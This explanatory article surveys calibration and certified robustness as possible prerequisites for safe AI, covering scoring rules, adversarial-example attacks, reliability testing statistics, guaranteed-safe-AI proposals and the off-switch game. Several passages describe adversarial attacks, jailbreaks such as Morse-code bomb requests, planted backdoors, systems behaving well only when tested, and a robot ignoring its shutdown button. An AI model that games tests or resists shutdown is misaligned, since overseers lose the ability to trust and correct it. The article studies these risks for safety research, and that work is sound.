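# Calibration and certified robustness: whether safe AI needs reliable uncertainty and proven guarantees

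## What calibration and certified robustness are

A machine-learning system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence should be true. A system is certifiably robust when there is a proof that no change of a defined kind to its input can alter its behaviour. Calibration is the older idea and comes from statistics and weather forecasting. Researchers became interested in certified robustness after the discovery in the 2010s that tiny, deliberate changes to a picture can make a neural network misclassify it.

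Some researchers think that deploying powerful AI safely requires calibration, certified robustness, or both. Others think that layers of well-tested safeguards can be enough. Much of the disagreement is technical, since it is unclear whether today's large models can have either property. Some of it comes from confusion, because both terms sound stronger than their definitions.

### Calibration

A classifier, meaning a program that sorts inputs into categories, typically returns a label and a number between 0 and 1, its confidence in that label. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

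$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A model is calibrated if, for every confidence level $p$, a fraction $p$ of the predictions it makes with that confidence are correct. The paper gives two cases where this matters. A self-driving car whose camera network is unsure whether the road is clear should rely more on its other sensors when braking, and a diagnostic network with low confidence should hand the patient over to a doctor. Both depend on confidence being low in the cases the network gets wrong.

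No finite test can check the definition exactly, because confidence varies continuously and few answers share the same value. The usual remedy is to sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of answers $n_m$ in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m \rvert$$

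Suppose a system answers 200 questions. It gives 90% confidence to 100 of its answers, and 70 of those are right. It gives 60% confidence to the other 100, and 60 of those are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest looking instead at the largest gap (the maximum calibration error), which here is 0.20.

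Neither number shows whether the system is overconfident or underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports average confidence minus accuracy. In the example, that is 75% minus 65%, or ten percentage points of overconfidence. The eleven language models tested in the paper, all from 2024 and 2025, averaged 88% confidence and got 79% of questions right.

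A more accurate model can be less well calibrated. On a standard set of small images, Guo and colleagues found that LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, had confidence close to its accuracy, whereas a 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but considerably overconfident. They suggest, without claiming to have shown the cause, that a large network soon labels almost every training example correctly, after which training can still reduce the loss by raising the network's confidence. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a 2021 study, found that some later families of image networks were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

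### Scoring rules, and what calibration leaves out

A system can pass a calibration check by changing only the confidence it reports. If the system above wrote 70% wherever it now writes 90%, its ECE would fall to zero, but its answers would stay the same. Weather forecasters have long known that where it rains on three days in ten, they can be perfectly calibrated by announcing a 30% chance of rain every day, even though these forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

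Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the missing quality sharpness, the degree to which a forecast concentrates its probability on few outcomes. They think forecasts should be as sharp as calibration allows. The umbrella problem also affects classifiers. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) points out that guessing uniformly among the categories of a balanced test set gives an ECE near zero but very low accuracy.

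A better grade rewards both qualities at once. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted one that forecasters could not game, and proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). For each forecast, his method squares the difference between the probability given to each category and what happened (1 or 0), then adds up the squares. The final score is the average of these sums over all forecasts. It ranges from 0, which is perfect, to 2, for complete certainty in the wrong outcome every time. In his example of ten real forecasts, it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.19, whereas saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

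The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. It is strictly proper because any other report gives a worse expected score. Suppose she believes the chance of rain is 70%. If she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. If she reports 100%, it is 0.3 × 2 = 0.60, which is worse because lower scores are better. If the rule used absolute differences instead of squared ones, her expected score would be 0.84 for reporting 70% and 0.60 for reporting 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

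Brier also checked calibration directly, in a longer series of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecaster gave a probability of 80% or more, it rained only about half the time. Brier advised adjusting the scale, but added that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not by itself show that forecasts are useful. To judge that, one also has to know how often the forecaster uses the extreme categories.

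Even sharp and well-calibrated estimates do not make a system safe. An AI agent that takes a million actions, each with a 0.1% risk of serious harm, can be expected to cause about 1,000 serious harms even if it estimates every risk correctly. The estimates help only if the system uses them to decide what to do, for instance by abstaining when its confidence is below a threshold. A threshold is of little use if every action carries the same 0.1% risk, because it would either allow all of them or block all of them.

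### Adversarial inputs and threat models

The other property concerns inputs deliberately chosen to make a system fail. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. The same change could also make a different network, trained on different data, misclassify the image, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

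*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the classic example. A well-known image network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers computed whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, then moved every value in that direction by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The change was invisible to the human eye, but the network now labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

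Their explanation is that many tiny changes add up. The simplest classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, sums the results and chooses a class by whether the total is positive. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers. If the weights have a typical size of 0.01, changing every number by 0.007 in the worst direction moves the total by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move the total by about 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though more complicated, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

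This is also why random noise is a poor substitute for an attacker. In an experiment on handwritten digits, the attack fooled an undefended network on 89.4% of images. Training the network on randomly perturbed digits hardly helped, as the error rate under attack was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Training it on the adversarial digits lowered the rate to 17.9%.

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which is the set of input changes or attacker powers that the claim covers. A system is robust at an input $x$ if its output stays the same for every $x'$ within the threat model of $x$. Image researchers most often allow any picture in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. The reason is that many image files discard differences smaller than 1/255 of the full range, so a sensible classifier should not react to them.

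Real attackers don't have to stay within $\varepsilon$, and Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, warn against focusing too much on the simplifying assumption that they do. Someone who wants to get a film past a copyright detector can rotate the image, and malware can evade a filter without resembling any particular harmless program. The attacker's access also matters. Some attacks assume full access to the network's internals, while a customer of an online service can only send inputs and look at the outputs.

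### Tests and certificates

The natural way to test whether a system is robust is to attack it, but a system that withstands one attack may still fail against another. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's probabilities instead of on hard labels, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) introduced three new attacks that succeeded every time, with or without the defence.

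OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) explains one way a vulnerable system can pass a robustness test. Most attacks follow a gradient. They measure how a small change to an image shifts the system's probabilities, then push further in the direction that makes an error more likely. If the system outputs only its top label, such as "airplane", small changes have no visible effect and the attack has no gradient to follow. But the system still misreads every image it misread before. An attacker can train a substitute network to imitate the system and find adversarial inputs for the substitute, which very often work on the original too.

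A certificate is a checkable proof, or a statistical bound with a stated error rate, that a property holds for every input in a defined set. It rules out failures within that set, subject to any stated error rate, whereas a test that finds no failure may have missed one.

The simple classifier from the panda discussion can be certified with one line of arithmetic. Its 150,000 weights of size 0.01 add up to about 1,500, so a change of at most $\varepsilon$ per value can move the total by at most 1,500 × $\varepsilon$. If the total for some image is 20, the decision can't flip unless the change per value reaches 20/1,500, or about 0.013, which is called the certified radius. The image is therefore safe at $\varepsilon$ = 0.007, and the proof covers all the possible altered images, far more than anyone could test. An attacker who knows the weights can flip the decision at $\varepsilon$ = 0.02.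 This shortcut doesn't work for deep networks. Proving anything about them takes more complex methods, such as randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over the network's classifications of many noisy copies of the input.

A certificate can prove that an output won't change under attack without showing that the output is correct. A smoke detector with no battery could be certified against any attack because it gives the same output whether or not there is smoke, which makes it as uninformative as the forecaster who says 30% every morning. A certificate for small pixel changes also doesn't cover stickers on a stop sign, an attack that OpenAI mentions as a danger to autonomous vehicles. Proofs can also be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that a peer-reviewed proof of the four colour theorem went unchallenged for years before someone found the flaw, which is a good reason to insist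 that proofs be checkable.

### Averages and worst cases

The most fundamental difference between the two properties is that calibration is an average over a distribution of cases, while certified robustness holds for every input in a set, however unlikely. Even the maximum calibration error is an average in this sense, because it measures the error in the worst bin, not on the worst input.

Machine learning has traditionally focused on average performance. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes the field's traditional assumption that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. An adversary breaks that assumption by choosing the inputs. Suppose a system handles 1,000 equally common kinds of request, gives each a 1% chance of a harmful response, and in fact always fails on ten of them and never on the rest. It is perfectly calibrated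 on the usual mix of requests, but a user who learns which ten fail can send only those and raise the failure rate to 100%.

An operator may learn nothing about such a user from confidence measured on ordinary inputs. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked their undefended digit network, its average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. Another type of network in the same paper, which responds strongly only to inputs close to ones it has learned, made mistakes on 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. Its drawback was that it generalised poorly. At least in a small case, then, a system can lack robustness and still have low confidence when it fails under attack, so it would be a mistake to treat the two properties as one.

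Certification gives a stronger guarantee than calibration, but only for inputs within a specified set. A calibration figure summarises behaviour over whatever mix of cases the testers collected. If that mix changes after deployment, which researchers call distribution shift, the figure may no longer hold.

### How both properties entered AI safety

Calibration entered AI safety through research on accidents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed five research problems about unintended harm from machine-learning systems, including robustness to distribution shift. They worried less about systems failing in unfamiliar conditions than about systems failing confidently. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its errors. An agent running a power grid might wrongly but confidently perceive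 a shortage in one region and overload the network.

According to the paper, a system that meets new conditions should often perform well, and should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a human. The paper describes better detection of such failures, and ultimately "statistical assurances about how often they'll happen", as critical to building safe and predictable systems. It also criticizes the very brittle implicit contract that comes with most machine learning, which promises good performance only if test conditions match training conditions, and calls for contracts with weaker terms that are easier to check.

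Amodei and colleagues wrote much less about adversaries and proofs. They put attacks on AI systems under "security", in a list of related problems outside the paper's scope. They praised the formal verification of the US aircraft collision avoidance system, but noted that such verification was often not feasible for modern machine learning. But within a year, OpenAI was describing adversarial examples as a concrete problem in AI safety that researchers could work on in the short term.

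By 2021 both properties were on the field's research agenda. Hendrycks and colleagues divided safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment (steering systems towards human values) and systemic safety. They put calibration under monitoring because it helps human overseers know when to trust a system and when to override it. They consider calibration harder on data unlike the training data, and they call for language models that attach calibrated confidence to whole sentences and paragraphs. They mention certification under robustness, in a single sentence that encourages researchers to improve it. Researchers still tend to separate accidents from attacks. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) observes that they have studied many central safety problems mainly in settings without an adversary.

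### What "prerequisite" can mean

Both agendas present these properties as research goals. The claim that safe AI requires them is stronger, and it can mean several things.

A property is sufficient for safety if every system that has it is safe, and necessary if every safe system has it. Neither calibration nor certified robustness is sufficient, so the remaining dispute is about whether they are necessary. The million-action agent is calibrated but does harm 1,000 times, and the dead smoke detector is perfectly robust but detects no fires.

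The claim that safe AI needs calibration and certified robustness is more plausible as a claim about justification than as a claim that every system without them causes unacceptable harm. The latter is plainly false, since spam filters are neither certified nor reliably calibrated, and people tolerate their errors. On the justification reading, an uncertified system might be perfectly safe, but its developers would have no adequate grounds for believing so, and without those grounds they should not deploy it. An opponent would have to show that other evidence, such as extensive testing or several independent safeguards, provides good enough grounds. If it does, calibration and certificates may still be valuable, but they are not prerequisites.

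How reliable a system must be depends on the stakes and on who chooses the inputs. A translation tool is acceptable even if it gets one sentence in a thousand wrong. But if an agent's worst action would be a catastrophe, keeping the chance of even one catastrophe in a million independent actions below 1% requires a risk per action below about one in a hundred million. If an attacker picks the actions, such an average may not apply. It also matters which part of the system must meet the standard. Certifying an entire language model is much harder than certifying a small program that checks the model's actions before they take effect.

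## The case that dangerous systems need proven bounds

Good average performance is enough when no single failure matters much. In *low stakes alignment*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour then matters, over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. A typical example is a translation tool that occasionally gets a sentence wrong.

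Christiano also gives a formula for the system's total loss compared with what an aligned system would have achieved. With a good enough training objective, this loss should stay within a constant multiple of $\rho k\sqrt{T}$, where $\rho$ is the largest loss one decision can cause, $k$ is the number of decisions made before retraining takes account of a mistake, and $T$ is the total number of decisions. The loss per decision then shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. He can't prove this for neural networks, but he expects something like it to hold. The formula doesn't help with catastrophes, because if one decision can destroy everything, $\rho$ is as large as the total value at stake and nobody can retrain the system afterwards.

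He roughly divides the alignment problem into low stakes and "handling catastrophes", and admits that he doesn't quite know how to define the second part. The case for proven bounds concerns the second part. Developers can't wait for a catastrophe and then fix its cause, so they need to know in advance that one is very unlikely. Advocates of proven bounds argue that testing can't establish this.

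### How much testing a low failure rate needs

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n} \quad \text{for small } p,$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than $3/n$, testers would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. So $n$ trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most about $3/n$.

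| Highest tolerable failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 34 years |

The last row is the usual requirement for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this requirement still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

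In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would have to wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure if they ran one copy of the system, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies. Test budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

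Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't reduce the failure rate fast enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated how quickly the failure rates of six experimental programs fell as programmers removed bugs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. A repair can also introduce a new bug, and only another long run of testing would rule that out.

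They also argue that someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000. Any greater confidence has to come from other evidence. A good track record adds only limited support. If a development method has met a very strict reliability target in all ten of its previous projects, similar reasoning gives it an 11/12 probability of meeting the target next time, which leaves about an 8% chance that it won't.

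This arithmetic is less discouraging for language models than it was for flight software, because developers can run thousands of copies at once. An agent whose risk per action must stay below one in a hundred million needs about 300 million failure-free test actions, which is expensive but not unreasonable. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) similarly conceded that, although their basic message still held for ordinary software, faster and cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The main doubt was now whether testers could trust the test equipment and the "oracle", which judges whether each result is correct.

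That doubt is serious for AI because nobody can read 300 million transcripts. If an oracle misses a random tenth of failures, the bound only loosens from $3/n$ to about $3.3/n$. But if it always misses one type of failure, such as subtly bad medical advice, the test gives no bound on that type, however many trials the developers run.

### When tests don't resemble use

The $3/n$ rule also assumes that test cases come from the same distribution as the cases the system will face in use. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) expect this assumption to fail for very capable systems. Their position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, is the best-known statement of the case for guarantees, and its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

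One reason to require proven bounds is that red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, can miss some that other attackers could exploit. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for several months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Suppose a model fails catastrophically on one request in a billion. A test on 300 million random requests has a 74% chance of missing the failure, but an attacker has to find it only once. Red-teamers don't sample at random either, but they would have to search at least as well as every future attacker. In the worst case, someone has planted a backdoor, which makes the model behave badly when it receives a hidden trigger and can be cryptographically hard to find without knowing that trigger.

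Test results may also stop applying because the world changes after the test. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a safety driver stepping in. They conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one per million miles, which is a little generous, since the 95% bound is three per million. More importantly, they argue that even this figure may not last, because people who get used to autonomous cars may drive more aggressively around them, and the test miles will then no longer resemble real ones. Powerful AI would create many unprecedented situations, so they advise developers to assume that distribution shift will happen.

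Finally, a system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. Neither of the 1993 papers had to consider this, because flight software doesn't try to pass its tests. If an AI system did, more trials of the same kind would add nothing, since each would measure how the system behaves when it detects a test.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a remedy with three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee must be quantitative and trustworthy, but it need not come from a formal proof or show that harm is impossible. They rank verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for humans to check) and consider levels 8 and above strong. Level 9 includes any sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 8 is a form of automated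 testing with a formula for how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unexamined. Critics doubt that anyone can write accurate enough world models and specifications for open-ended settings.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridges. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers came to understand the theory better. This comparison supports the value of theory more than the need for proof, because engineers don't prove mathematically that a bridge will stand. They calculate the load and then build for a larger one. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this approach mostly fails for software. A bridge that can carry 40 tonnes will also carry 30, whereas a program that handles a difficult input correctly may still fail on an easy one. If that is right, AI developers lack the safety margins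 that let bridge builders manage without proofs, so the comparison supports the paper's conclusion more than it first appears to.

### Why backups don't settle the matter

Engineers often build very reliable systems out of less reliable parts by adding backups, an approach Dalrymple and colleagues themselves mention. If two components each fail at most once in $n$ cases, and fail independently, they fail together at most once in $n^2$. For example, several different models could check for malicious inputs.

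This argument depends mostly on the assumption of independence. Butler and Finelli analysed a system in which three teams each write a version of the same program and the computer takes a majority vote. Suppose each version fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. With one input per second, the risk of system failure is then about one in a hundred million per hour. Without independence, the hourly risk could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

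Testing can't confirm that the versions fail independently at this level, because testers would have to measure how often they fail together, which is about as hard as measuring the failure rate of the whole system. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. After a century of testing, the testers would most likely have seen no joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

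Experiments at lower reliability levels have contradicted the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for every programmer. The same could be true of AI safeguards, particularly if developers build them all from similar language models. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether current alignment techniques have failure modes in common. Littlewood and Strigini report that separately written backup versions still improved reliability, though by much less than independence would imply.

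None of this shows that proof succeeds where testing fails. Butler and Finelli note that, for extremely reliable systems, experiments can't show whether formal verification works better than redundant versions of the software, so engineers must choose between them by extrapolation or non-experimental reasoning. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Butler favoured formal methods for life-critical computers, but he and Johnson say in *Design for Validation* that verification is tractable only if engineers design the system with it in mind. Developers don't design large language models to be verified.

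### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, the case runs as follows.

1. Some AI systems can cause a catastrophe through a single failure, or soon will. (Open. It depends on what the systems can do and what access people give them.)
2. Nobody should deploy such a system without good grounds for believing that the risk of catastrophe is below a strict limit. (A value judgement.)
3. Passing tests provides such grounds only if there are enough tests for the limit, the tests resemble real use, and the testers can recognise a failure. (Statistics, and hard to dispute.)
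4. Testers of very capable systems can't meet these conditions. (Open. Some methods estimate rare failures with far fewer trials than plain sampling, and developers may learn to detect systems that behave differently under test.)
5. Layers of imperfect safeguards don't provide good enough grounds either, because they may fail together. (Open. Joint failures are a real danger, but how common they are among AI safeguards is an empirical question.)
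6. Therefore nobody should deploy such a system without a proven bound on the risk.

Aviation regulators have not acted on the second premise, though most people would accept it in the abstract. Littlewood and Strigini report that the standard for flight software gave guidelines for good practice but set no numerical limit on software errors, on the grounds that no available method could verify one with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered this insufficient and preferred to design the wider system so that no program has to be extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide any further reliability required.

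If nobody can produce a proven bound for a large AI model, the argument still applies, and it implies that developers should keep dangerous systems out of use or rebuild them in a form they can verify. The argument assumes that a proof would give better grounds for trusting a system than tests do. That is true only if the assumptions behind the proof are more reliable than the assumption that tests resemble real use, and whether they are is also an open question.

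In their abstract, Dalrymple and colleagues promise to argue for the "necessity" of their approach, but they conclude only that it "may be necessary". They accept that there may be other routes to a guarantee, such as extracting an understandable policy from a neural network and proving things about that policy directly. They also recommend defence in depth (several layers of protection), monitoring during use, a trustworthy backup system, and continued investment in cheaper methods such as red-teaming, because nobody knows when dangerous capabilities will arrive. On this reading, they argue for adding guarantees to the other safeguards, and against relying on tests alone when the stakes are highest.

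### Proof as the only path

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, had made a stronger claim a year earlier. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes mathematical proof as the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most cognitive work.

Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful hardware to run only proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. This would block a terrorist who wanted to release an engineered virus at every stage. The design software would not produce the virus, the DNA synthesiser would not make it, and the drones would not spread it, because each step would lack a safety proof. AI could write both the code and the proofs, because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. One existing proof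 checker is only 300 lines long. People would have to trust the checker and the specification, but not the AI. Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the deployed software to be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. Instead, AI would rewrite what the networks have learned as ordinary code.

Their argument that nothing else will work starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models of a theory has a proof. Since computers have finitely many states, they reason, a safety property without a proof must have a violation, and a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find it. For a finite machine this is correct in principle, because either some sequence of inputs leads to a forbidden state or an exhaustive check would prove that none does. But a machine with just 300 bits of memory has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ states, more than the number of atoms in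 the observable universe. A system can be safe even if nobody ever finds the proof, so the lack of a known proof doesn't mean there is a flaw. If there is one, it may be as hard for an attacker to find as a proof would have been for the defender.

Tegmark and Omohundro partly anticipate this. They grant that infrastructure could be provably safe even if nobody wrote down the proofs, but say that people would then have to make decisions without guarantees, when a clever adversary can manufacture evidence. This worry is reasonable, but it supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. The paper moves between claiming that proof is the only way to *guarantee* safety, which is close to true by definition, and claiming that it is the only way to *avoid disaster*, which is a much stronger claim. It also overstates the case against testing when it says that "absence of evidence of risk isn't evidence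 of its absence". If the tests resemble real use, a long run without failures is limited evidence of low risk, and the $3/n$ rule gives the strength of that evidence.

Their forecast about verification has held up better. In 2023 they predicted that AI might soon prove properties of programs far faster and better than people could. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that had previously taken experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, which is a point against relying on tests. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. Verifying conventional software clearly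 takes much less effort now than it did then. This makes the plan to surround AI with verified software more realistic, but it doesn't show that anyone can verify a large neural network or rewrite one as ordinary code.

Gödel's work has also inspired the opposite recommendation. In June 2026, the US standards institute NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends the reasoning behind his incompleteness theorems to AI. Those theorems concern the limits of what formal systems can prove. NIST presents its proof as support for securing AI systems through continuous monitoring and updating. The two positions are partly compatible, since a general limit on proof need not rule out proving a particular property of a particular program.

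### Proof in official research agendas

Research agendas agreed on by many institutions treat guaranteed safety as one approach among several. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Its planning committee included Tegmark, Russell and Bengio, so advocates of guarantees were well represented. The document nevertheless adopts a defence-in-depth model and divides research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after deployment. "Guaranteed safety by design" is the last of six topics under building systems, alongside better training data, robustness training and the removal of hazardous capabilities. It adds that guarantees covering only some of a system's modules would still leave less for humans to control actively.

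The agenda acknowledges that current tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. In one of its examples, a model consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, and researchers discovered this only after its release. The agenda also says that current methods of quantitative and formal verification can't provide strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced systems. Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), again includes verification in its chapter on developing systems, after specification and design.

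## The case that a safe system must know how uncertain it is

Other researchers base safety on an AI system's own uncertainty, which could make it stop or ask a human even in situations its developers never thought of. This approach depends heavily on calibration.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), by Jessica Taylor and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists eight open problems. One is inductive ambiguity identification, which means training a system to detect when its training data don't settle how to classify a new case, and to tell a human. Suppose a cleaning robot has learned what rubbish is from pictures of crumpled paper in bins. A crumpled banknote on a desk is rubbish by the rule "crumpled paper" but not by the rule "things people have thrown away", and the training pictures fit both rules equally well. An ordinary classifier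 applies whichever rule it learned, perhaps with 99% confidence. Calibration tests on more pictures of bins wouldn't reveal the problem, because both rules give the right answer there. A robot that could identify the ambiguity would ask a human before throwing the banknote away.

### The Off-Switch Game

Asking takes time, so a system needs a reason to do it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty can provide that reason. In the paper's model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can take an action at once, bypassing human oversight, or it can defer by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off. It can also switch itself off, which is worth 0.

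Deferring is free in the paper, but a small cost makes the role of calibration easier to see. Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −20 to the human, who knows which and blocks bad actions. Deferring costs 1.5. If $p$ is the probability that the action is good, the expected values are

$$\text{act} = 10p - 20(1-p), \qquad \text{defer} = 10p - 1.5.$$

| Probability that the action is good | Act | Defer | Switch off | Best option |
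|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 4.5 | 0 | Defer |
| 95% | 8.5 | 8.0 | 0 | Act |

If the true probability is 60% but the robot estimates it at 95%, the robot acts, and the human gets −2 on average instead of 4.5. The robot has the right goal and reasons correctly from its estimate. Its only fault is overconfidence, which harms the human here once the estimate exceeds 92.5%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by deferring if deferring carries no penalty and the human always chooses correctly. The robot strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. In the example, its gain over the next best option is the smaller of $10p$ and $20(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability it assigns to the action being good. The gain is 6 at 60%, 1 at 95%, and 0 if the robot is certain. A robot at 95% therefore stops deferring if the penalty for deferring exceeds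 1.

Humans also make mistakes. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. If the human in the table wrongly blocked a tenth of good actions and allowed a tenth of bad ones, a robot at 95% would prefer to act even if deferring were free (8.5 against 8.45). For a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the gain from deferring:

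$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the robot's estimate, $\pi'$ is how steeply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot does better by deferring when it is unsure and the human's choices track the value of the action, but worse when it is fairly sure and the human often overrules it.

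Designers can't solve this by making the robot unsure about everything. In the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. More uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. An overconfident robot, however, is hard to correct. Safety in this model therefore requires that the robot not be overconfident about what people value, but it doesn't require full calibration.

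*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) comes closer to claiming that uncertainty is necessary. It proves that if the human is not perfectly rational, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain. But the proof is about robots that decide for themselves whether to stay correctable. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists two other ways to stop an agent from resisting shutdown. Designers can adjust its rewards so that it is indifferent to shutdown, or build it to behave as if shutdown will never happen.

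### When the uncertainty is wrong or runs out

The proof that deferring never hurts assumes that the robot's probabilities are the right ones given its evidence. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a shutdown button exists for the cases where something like this has gone wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general setting in which a robot learns what a human wants while trying to provide it.)

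In one of his examples, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error, in which case the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human says. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human loses on average under any strategy. A shutdown button doesn't help if the robot can ignore it.

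This robot correctly gives each of the human's possible preferences a 50% chance, but it uses a wrong formula to turn preferences into values and has no doubt about that formula. Carey notes that a wrong prior (the probabilities the robot starts with) can cause the same problem. In the earlier example, a robot whose prior rules out the −20 outcome has no reason to defer, and no evidence can change that, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero.

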